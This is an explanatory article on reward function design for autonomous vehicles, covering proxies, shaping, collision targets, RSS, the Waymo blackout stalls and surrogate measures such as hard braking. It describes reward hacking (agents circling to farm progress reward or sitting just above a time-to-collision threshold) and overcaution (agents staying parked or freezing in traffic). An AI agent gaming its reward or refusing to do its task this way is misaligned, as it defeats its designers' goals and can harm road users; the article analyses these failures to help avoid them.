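# Choosing reward functions for autonomous vehicles: safety, speed, energy use and comfort

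## What a reward function tells a driving agent

A reward function for an autonomous vehicle is a rule that gives the driving agent (the software that chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake) a numerical score for what happens at each step of a trip. It might add a point for each kilometre covered and deduct many points for hitting something. The agent then learns, or plans, to make its total score as large as possible. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error, guided by rewards instead of examples to copy.

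Most people would want a reward function to count avoiding crashes first. But passengers also want to arrive soon and without feeling sick, operators pay for electricity and tyres, and the car's behaviour affects everyone else on the road. These goals conflict. Driving more slowly usually lowers the risk of a crash but makes the trip longer, and accelerating hard uses more energy and makes the ride less comfortable to save a few seconds. The designer has to decide, in numbers, how much of one goal is worth how much of another, and a well-trained agent will act on those numbers even where they are wrong.

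### One trip with three possible endings

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) tests reward functions by calculating the return for a few very simple trips, which takes only arithmetic.

Take a journey of 10 km across town. The car can stay parked where it is. It can drive the whole way and arrive. Or it can drive well for 5 km and then crash. Suppose the reward function pays 1 point per kilometre and deducts a fixed penalty for a collision:

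| Trip | Return if a collision costs 10 | Return if a collision costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive | 10 | 10 |
| Crash halfway | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Nearly everyone would prefer arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. The penalty of 10 produces that order, but with the penalty of 3, crashing scores higher than staying parked.

The return of a trip τ is $G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where R is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in situation $s_{t+1}$. Because the same policy can produce different trips, the agent looks for the policy π with the largest average, or expected, return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$. With the penalty of 10, a policy that arrives on 99 trips in 100 and crashes halfway on the other has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.85. This is far higher than the 0 for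 staying parked, although few people would accept a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred.

Many training methods also discount rewards, which means they give a reward less weight the further in the future it is. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for about a quarter of one per cent of its full value, and a bonus for arriving after fifteen minutes counts for practically nothing. Knox and colleagues calculate without discounting, which they regard as right for a task with a definite end, and the figures in the table above are also undiscounted. Nearly all the work they reviewed uses discounting anyway, because it helps learning.

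### Where driving systems use such scores

An agent that learns by trial and error usually does so in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 peer-reviewed papers that train or test agents in CARLA, an open-source simulator.

Commercial developers also use rewards to train driving agents. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company trains its driving software in simulation, with rewards or penalties for its actions, while a second model called the Critic evaluates the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic evaluates compliance with traffic law, smoothness through turns and braking comfort as well as crashes. The same post explains why the simulator has to run in closed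 loop, with surrounding traffic that reacts to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other vehicles do not respond to the car, so the agent cannot learn what its own swerve or sudden stop would have caused.

Reinforcement learning often follows imitation. BC-SAC, an earlier Waymo system, started by copying human driving and used more than 100,000 miles of real data. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), adding a reward signal made the system significantly more robust in difficult scenarios.

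The chip maker NVIDIA has put more of the detail in public. NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, an open training framework, runs a policy in a simulator, scores the finished drives and trains on the scores. In a guide from May 2026, NVIDIA prints a complete starter reward for it:

reward = 1.0 × progress − 10 × collision − 5 × leaving the road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

The guide gives no unit for progress, so its −10 for a collision could be a severe penalty or a negligible one. Ignoring the last two terms, a crash halfway through the 10 km trip scores 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 if progress is the fraction of the route covered, but 5,000 − 10 = 4,990 if progress is in metres. The parked car scores 0 in both cases.

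The learning method that *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) sets out for NVIDIA's driving model of the same name shows how a reward changes behaviour. The model makes a group of attempts, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The better an attempt did relative to the average, the more weight it gets when the model updates. If the attempts were the three trips in the table, with a collision penalty of 10, the average would be 1.67 and the differences would be +8.33 for arriving, −1.67 for staying parked and −6.67 for crashing. With a penalty of 3, the average would be 4 and the differences would be +6, −4 and −2, so the update would push the model away from staying parked more strongly than from crashing.

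A car can also use a score without learning from it. A conventional planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, computes a cost for each and follows the one with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so a badly chosen one causes the same problems. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) write that the limitations they describe also apply to the objective functions inside planners.

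Researchers also rank finished systems by score. The main metric in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. A car that completes the route without infractions scores 100, and one that stays parked scores 0. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 times the factor, so it outranks the parked car unless the factor is zero. This ranking does little harm in a contest where every entrant has to drive, but it would matter if someone trained an agent on the score.

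Some driving agents are trained on benchmark scores. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a model that predicts a car's score on the NAVSIM benchmark and uses the prediction directly as the reward. The trained policy's driving score on a separate closed-loop test rose from 40.2 to 51.4, a large gain, though this is also a benchmark score. With added reward terms for legality and for following the route command, safety improved across several models and efficiency fell slightly.

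Scoring code also has bugs. In NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition for driving software, the organisers found that a car could collect violations in some scenes while following the recorded drive exactly. In October they corrected a second fault, which had produced false failures, and re-scored the existing official results. Re-scoring would not be enough for an agent trained on the faulty scores, which would need retraining.

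### Objectives, proxies and shaping

An objective is an outcome that people care about for its own sake, such as arriving soon or not getting hurt. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of an objective because the two usually change together. Reward shaping is meant to make learning easier by adding reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good outcomes.

Reaching the destination is an objective. A reward given only on arrival measures it exactly, but gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, because an agent that fails in the first 200 metres of every attempt gets the same zero as one that fails at the last junction. Designers therefore often reward distance travelled or current speed at each step, as Abouelazm and colleagues report in their review. Both are proxies for progress, and a car can earn the full reward for either while driving away from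 its destination. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the goal is also unreliable, because the correct route may bend away from the goal. The review favours distance along the planned route.

Rewarding a car for staying near the centre of the lane is a common example of shaping. Staying there is usually sensible, but it is not the purpose of a trip. In one racing-game study that Knox and colleagues discuss, the reward encouraged the car to hold the middle of the track, and the researchers noted that it missed the best racing line partly for that reason. Another published reward function penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Thirteen of the 19 publications in the Knox survey contain shaping of this sort.

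Adding a shaping reward is safe when it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. One way to achieve this is to reward each step towards the goal and subtract the same amount for each step back, so that driving in a circle adds no net reward. Without the subtraction, an agent can circle forever, collecting the progress reward on every lap and never arriving. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

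Some designers try to do without shaping. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, part of the documentation for a simple driving simulator, recommends a reward with a speed term and a collision term but no bonus for keeping a safe distance. The agent should discover the safe distance by itself, because the car in front might brake at any time. This design still rewards speed, which is a proxy. The simulator also never gives negative rewards, because an agent that expected to keep losing points might cause a collision to end the trip.

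Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy tracks its objective across ordinary behaviour, but an agent searching for the highest score will find the unusual behaviour where the two diverge.

Objectives also compete with one another, which Knox and colleagues distinguish from the problem of proxies. People want both to save fuel and to avoid collisions, and a penalty on fuel use could in principle discourage the burst of acceleration that gets a car out of danger. If the weights are right, though, the collision penalty is so much larger than the fuel penalty that the agent accelerates, and any trade-off it does make between the two leaves people better off overall. Gaining lane-centring points by taking a less safe path has no such justification. The argument depends heavily on the weights being right, but it does show that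 better weights can fix a conflict between objectives, while a proxy under strong enough optimisation needs replacing or some limit on the optimisation. *Alpamayo-R1* limits the optimisation by penalising the model during training for moving far from its earlier, imitation-trained version, partly to prevent over-optimisation of a noisy or biased reward.

### Eight outcomes that a driving score might count

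Knox and colleagues name eight kinds of outcome that may contribute to how good a drive was:

- progress to the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel consumption (for an electric car, battery charge)
- wear on the vehicle
- the passenger's experience
- effects on the world outside the vehicle, including other road users, the public body that maintains the road, pollution and the climate

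A designer has to find a measurement for each and then combine them into one number, most often as a weighted sum.

An outcome left out of a reward function has no effect on the score. On the 10 km trip, with its point per kilometre and its collision penalty, one car might slow gently for every red light while another accelerates hard between lights, brakes late and throws its passenger against the seat belt. If both arrive without a collision, both score 10. If rough driving gained even a hundredth of a point elsewhere in the score, the agent would have reason to choose it every time. Knox and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which an agent rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may learn to drive with high acceleration and high jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). By their count, which they admit is subjective, each of the ten reward functions they examined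 most closely lacked at least one of the eight outcomes.

NVIDIA's starter reward has no term for time, energy, wear or comfort. Its small deduction for straying from the recorded path probably accounts for some of these indirectly, because the driver who made the recording presumably cared about a smooth ride and an early arrival, but it is hard to know how much it accounts for them. The deduction applies equally whether leaving the path makes the ride better or worse. NVIDIA presents the formula as a first version and advises developers to add terms for the failures they see in simulation.

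Adding terms can also distort the reward when two of them measure the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. It counts damage to the car twice but injury to a pedestrian only once.

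## Why a target of zero collisions is not enough

The simplest reward function for safety deducts one point for each collision and counts nothing else. The trouble with it follows from three premises.

1. The agent's score depends only on collisions.
2. Any car that moves in traffic has some chance of a collision, however small.
3. A car parked off the road has almost none.

The policy with the highest expected return is therefore to stay parked.

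On the 10 km trip across town, staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −1. If the car crashes on a fraction p of its trips, driving has an expected return of −p, which is −0.01 for one crash in a hundred trips and −0.000001 for one in a million. Both are below 0, so even a very safe car would score better by staying parked. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points doesn't change this, because it only multiplies every score by 1,000. A car that could never crash would score 0 whether it drove or stayed parked, so the agent would still have no reason to leave.

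A weaker form of the problem can occur in training, even with a reward for progress. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 1,000 for a collision. A beginner that crashes halfway on every second trip has an expected return of −492.5, so it does better by staying parked. A skilled driver that crashes halfway on one trip in a thousand has an expected return of about 9 and should drive. But a beginner that stays parked gets no practice, so it may never become skilled. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning training with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full size as the driving improves.

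### Requiring the car to finish the trip

We can get the car moving by requiring it to complete the trip and then choosing the policy with the fewest collisions among those that do, but this adds a second objective that must be specified in detail. The requirement needs a deadline, because otherwise the safest way to cross town is probably to wait until four in the morning and then drive very slowly, and adding a deadline makes travel time part of the reward. It also needs exceptions, because a car that comes to a flooded road should give up the trip.

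A reward function can also reward arrival without requiring it. One in the Knox survey, for crossing a junction, gives 1 point for reaching the far side and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. A car that crosses safely in 10 seconds scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a car that waits at the line for 20 seconds, the time limit in the simpler scenarios, scores −1.

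Rewarding a vehicle for the share of its route completed can give equal scores to policies that passengers value very differently. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two policies for a ride service. One always stops exactly halfway, while the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average half a route per trip, so they earn the same progress reward, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

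Knox and colleagues point out that even kilometres per collision, a common safety statistic, measures progress as well as crashes. The ratio is undefined for a parked car, which has no kilometres and no collisions.

### Counting collisions across the whole road system

Another defence of the pure collision count is to include every collision in the city. If a robotaxi stays parked, its would-be passenger may travel with a worse driver, so parking the robotaxi could increase the total.

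Suppose robotaxis have r collisions per million kilometres, the cars their passengers would otherwise use have h, and a share f of robotaxi kilometres replaces travel in those cars. Assume that the other passengers would have stayed at home or taken a train, at negligible risk. Every million robotaxi kilometres then adds r collisions and prevents fh, so the total falls if f is greater than r/h. With r = 1 and h = 5, more than 20% of robotaxi kilometres have to replace car travel. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's figure that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco, which would put the threshold at 12% for crashes of that severity.

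This is a real argument for driving, and it does not depend on anyone wanting to reach a destination. Its weak point is f, which has to be estimated because the car's sensors cannot measure what a passenger would have done otherwise. The estimate will differ between a Friday night outside a bar and a weekday morning beside a railway station. Driving empty between passengers also lowers f. Oddly, the resulting policy would have the car turn away anyone who would otherwise take the train. And a planner with control over all traffic, not just one fleet, would still get the fewest collisions by keeping everybody at home.

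### Causing no collisions

A weaker target than never being in a collision is never causing one. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) expressed this target as a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", the paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), rejects a target of zero collisions. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the paper argues that forbidding a car from entering that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS instead draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.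 It formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, RSS defines a minimum following distance. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, in the same direction:

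$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $a_{\text{min brake}}$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $a_{\text{max brake}}$ is the hardest the front car is expected to brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, in the worst case. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, and the plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

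In an example with illustrative values, one car follows another and both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min brake}}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the gap was still safe just before, there is room to stop. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous moment, so a car that follows the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than the formula assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a computer theorem prover to confirm that this kind of driving along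 a lane is collision-free.

RSS is a much better safety target than zero collisions because a car can obey it while moving, but a parked car obeys it too. With the same illustrative values, a stationary car behind another stationary car needs a gap of about 0.4 m, and only because the formula allows for the rear car pulling away. If the gap is smaller, RSS requires the car not to start driving, so a car that stays parked still complies. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of duties and permissions, interprets it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. A permission creates no incentive to move, so another part of the reward has to provide one.

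### Excess caution and the freezing robot

Most overcautious cars still drive, but they wait too long or leave gaps so large that traffic backs up behind them. RSS can produce this behaviour if a designer chooses extreme parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider assuming that the car in front can brake infinitely hard, which means treating every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example above, this increases the safe distance from 40 m to 65 m. The assumption covers more emergencies, but they conclude that it does not allow normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the parameter values.

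A related failure in robotics is called the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines it in robots that move through crowds. A typical planner predicts where each pedestrian might walk, treats those areas as blocked and searches for a path through what remains. In a dense crowd the blocked areas join up, so the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

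Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions would do little to solve this. Even if a planner knew exactly where each person would walk if the robot were absent, a tight crowd may leave no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that predicts each pedestrian separately from the robot ignores this cooperation.

In the crowd experiments in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as a remote human operator at densities near one person per square metre. A leading planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so treating people as obstacles that would never make way did not make it safer. A simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

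These were small robots among pedestrians, whereas a car that wrongly expects someone to give way can kill that person. Cars still face the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes only when the gap is large enough that nobody else has to adjust. They accept this as a possible reading of "careful" but reject it as overcautious, because in most places such a car would block traffic.

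### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though some cars may have stopped more than once.

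Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they have understood the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars sat in the road waiting for answers. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43 cars if all of them were on shift. A Waymo product director quoted by The Voice of San Francisco blamed both the scale of the blackout and "our system's cautious approach" to dark junctions.

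SFCTA says the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

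Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without incident. If so, a reward function that counted only the fleet's own collisions would have rated its driving that evening as perfect.

Asking for confirmation makes sense for one car at one broken traffic light, but it failed in the blackout because more than a thousand cars shared the same small group of helpers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent may have difficulty untangling them. Waymo's explanation concerns a procedure that its staff set up, so the blackout is not evidence about a trained reward function. But an agent could cause the same jam if its reward function never penalized stopping when the agent was unsure.

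Waymo paused the service that night and afterwards changed several things:

- Its cars now receive information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.
- It revised its emergency procedures and gave its hotline staff more training.
- It introduced a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, and says that it can bring in more staff during large incidents.

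At a city hearing in March 2026, the company's representatives would not say how many extra staff they had hired or how long the cars had obstructed traffic. They also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software. A state law with a deadline of July 2026 requires operators to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds.

A stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 had a different cause. At least 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the roads, which police blamed on a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped robotaxis. The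 premise that a stationary car has almost no crash risk does not hold in a live traffic lane.

Waymo has had more trouble in San Francisco since the blackout. Dozens of its cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and several ran out of battery (The Next Web, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026). In November several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams, and the company paused its service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

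Making driverless cars bolder would not fix all of these problems. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a July 2026 announcement from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, describes "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had blocked ambulances, while others had driven into active emergency scenes. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 because cars had entered construction zones, and that the company stopped freeway rides in every market. Keeping a fleet off certain roads is a form of staying parked, and it can be the right decision when the risk is too high. Under a reward function with only a collision term, staying parked would be the best choice on every road at all times.

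### Vision Zero as a goal

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed, by a large majority, a road safety bill based on Vision Zero. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) describe it as the philosophy that eventually no one will be killed or seriously injured on the roads, and they hold that safety cannot be traded for mobility.

Vision Zero's target is zero deaths and serious injuries, not zero collisions. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* denies that the main problem is that accidents occur. On this view, replacing a crossroads with a roundabout is a good investment if it prevents deaths, even if minor collisions increase.

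A reward of minus one per collision treats all collisions as equally bad. Suppose an agent has to choose between certainly scraping a barrier and taking a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian. Its expected reward is −1 if it scrapes the barrier and −0.1 if it endangers the pedestrian, so it endangers the pedestrian. Some designers roughly account for severity. For example, one reward function in the Knox survey makes the collision penalty grow with the square of the car's speed.

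Defenders of Vision Zero argue on moral grounds that nobody sets an acceptable number of deaths for an airline or a factory, and that road users deserve the same standard. People will always make mistakes, they argue, so those who design roads and vehicles have a duty to make the mistakes survivable. A target of, say, 200 deaths a year would treat those deaths as acceptable in advance.

Critics, especially those who favour cost-benefit analysis, object that no country can reach zero while people still travel at useful speeds. They argue that the money needed to prevent the last few road deaths could save more lives if spent on hospitals. Travellers also accept small risks every day to arrive sooner, and the critics see no reason for policy to ignore that choice. The moral case for the target is also open to question. Norwegian officials presented Vision Zero as more ethical than other approaches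 to road safety, or even as the only ethical one, and *Ethics and transport safety policy* (Elvebakk, 2005) examines whether it is ethically distinct from them.

The critics are right that a society trades safety against mobility whenever it allows driving. Taken literally, the statement that safety cannot be traded for mobility means that safety always comes first, so nobody could drive. But Sweden and Norway kept their roads open. Officials there pursued Vision Zero alongside the aim of letting people travel, which was too obvious to need stating.

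Treating a casualty count as the aim can mislead, because the count can fall without the street becoming safer. The transport publication TransportXtra points out that fewer people may be killed or seriously injured because people have abandoned the street, for instance when children stop walking to school. If 1,000 children walk along a road and two are seriously injured in a year, the risk to each is 0.2%. If frightened parents then start driving their children, only 200 still walk, and one is injured the next year, the count has halved but the risk to each child who walks has risen to 0.5%. TransportXtra takes the goal of Vision Zero to be more people on the street and fewer casualties among them.

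A target of zero collisions works as a goal for people because they also have other aims and would not accept leaving every car parked as a solution. A driving agent is trained only to maximize its reward, so it will stay parked if that scores highest. A developer can still adopt Vision Zero as a company goal, investigating every serious injury as a failure and working to prevent another. But the reward function that trains the car needs both a collision penalty that reflects severity and a reward for making progress on the trip.

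## Near misses and other stand-ins for safety

Even a well-chosen collision penalty teaches a competent driver very little, because competent drivers rarely crash. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, puts the rate for American drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. An agent that drove equally well would complete about 85,000 trips of 10 km for each crash. It would then have to work out which of its decisions before the impact had been the mistake.

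Designers therefore look for events that happen more often than crashes and usually accompany them. Many use near misses, encounters that came close to a collision by some stated measure.

### How many miles it takes to measure safety

Because crashes are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a finished car is safe. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. The chance of a death in any one mile, F, was therefore about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the chance of no death in that mile was R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

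A fleet that was no safer than human drivers could still get through n miles by luck. For a confidence level C of 95%, the chance of such luck has to be no more than 5%:

$$R^n = 1 - C \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln R is almost exactly −F, the required distance is roughly 3/F. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

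That is the most favourable case. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, by the version of the formula that allows for failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Tests based on less serious events need much less driving. Going 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate for that event.

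Fleets have grown since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. At that pace Waymo would have passed 275 million by about July. But the 275 million figure applies to a single, unchanging driver. Strictly speaking, a developer who retrains the policy has to start counting again, so nobody could compare a dozen candidate reward functions this way.

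### Four common measures

**Time to collision** is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. If the car in front is 20 m away and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of such measures, gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for danger.

The calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) notes that it is valid only when the vehicle behind is faster. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the value as infinite whenever the predicted paths do not meet.

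If another car cuts in, leaving a gap of 2 m, and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, the safest possible value. Yet if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind takes half a second to respond and then brakes equally hard, they collide 0.75 seconds after the front car starts braking. With the illustrative values used earlier, the RSS following-distance rule would have required a gap of about 40 m. A modified time to collision that includes acceleration would also be infinite until the front car braked, when it would drop to 0.7 seconds.

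**Post-encroachment time** is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other entering it. If a turning car clears that area one second before a cyclist arrives, the post-encroachment time is one second. Salah and colleagues mention thresholds of up to 6 seconds. They also point out that the value is unknown until the second road user arrives, so a planner cannot use it to avoid that encounter. A training program could still deduct reward afterwards if the value was low.

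A **hard-braking count** is the number of times a car decelerates faster than a set threshold. Google's researchers use 3 m/s² (Arora and Li, 2026, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*), while a study of New Jersey highways used 6 ft/s², or about 1.8 m/s². Counts made with such different thresholds are not comparable.

**A disengagement** occurs when a human test driver takes over from the automated system, or when the system hands control back. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse these incidents to work out whether the car would have crashed without help. The raw count depends on how cautious the test driver is as well as how well the car drives, so a company could lower it by telling its test drivers to wait a second longer before intervening. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no such disengagements, even if it drives badly.

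Some training rewards already include these measures. Delavari and colleagues list penalties for a low time to collision and rewards for keeping a safe time gap behind the car in front. *RAPiD* (2026) uses a driving score that includes time to collision as a reward.

### Evidence that hard braking predicts crashes

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. The crash data came from ten years of police reports, covering about 1.7 million crashes on those roads. The braking data came from cars using Google's Android Auto in September 2025. Eighteen times as many segments had a recorded hard-braking event as had a reported crash, and this wider coverage is the measure's main advantage.

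The researchers fitted a regression that controlled for traffic volume, road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. Road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both states, and the link was statistically significant. One freeway merge near San Francisco had about 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways, and a crash every six weeks for a decade.

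The link was much stronger in Virginia than in California, however. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, infrastructure and local driving habits might explain the gap. They also acknowledge that only things that change slowly, such as the layout of the road, can link one month of braking to ten years of crashes.

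Other studies also find a link, and some find that it depends on the setting:

- *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, the New Jersey study, matched 8.5 million telemetry records with about 45,000 crashes from the second half of 2024. Each extra harsh-braking event on a one-mile segment went with about 1% more expected crashes.
- Joshi, Bamney and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure*, found a strong overall correlation. But the ratio of hard braking to crashes varied notably between peak hours, quieter periods and night, and the association was stronger on freeways than on other roads.
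- *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison at eight junctions with traffic lights, using 4.5 years of crash data. Hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 m) before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. A plausible reason is that hard braking so far back means drivers are meeting a queue they did not expect.

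A designer who includes hard braking in a reward function must decide how many hard brakings to count as equivalent to one crash, and these findings suggest that no single number will work. Li and colleagues' averages for California work out to roughly 4,000 hard brakings per crash on arterial roads and 600 on freeways. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025), a US transport report, cites an earlier figure of about 147 per crash in a work zone. The figures probably differ partly because the studies define and record hard braking differently.

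A more serious limitation is that all of these studies compare places. They show that roads where people often brake hard tend to have more crashes, which helps a highway authority decide where to rebuild a junction. But a reward function scores what one car does on whatever road it is on, and on a dangerous road a driver may avoid a crash by braking hard. Arora and Li state that their results "do not draw conclusions about location-independent driving behavior risk".

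Researchers can estimate crash risk from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, fits a curve to the most severe encounters in a data set and extends it to the point of contact. Salah and colleagues describe work by Anis and colleagues that applied this method to time to collision, using data from automated vehicles on arterial roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method gives a probability of a crash, which counting encounters below a threshold does not. But the curve describes the driving that produced the data, and training a policy to avoid low times to collision would probably change the curve's shape.

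### How optimisation breaks the link

Unlike the drivers in the braking studies, an agent trained to reduce its hard-braking count would be trying to lower that number, and it could do so in ways that leave the crash risk unchanged or make it worse. Researchers have observed agents protecting a score by becoming overcautious or barely moving. The other failures described here are deductions from how the measures work.

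The training reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) deducts 0.1 whenever the time to collision is below a threshold, which varies at random between 0 and 10 seconds from one simulated driver to another. A driver with a 4-second threshold loses the same amount at 3.9 seconds as at half a second and nothing at 4.1 seconds, so it can avoid the deduction by staying just above the threshold.

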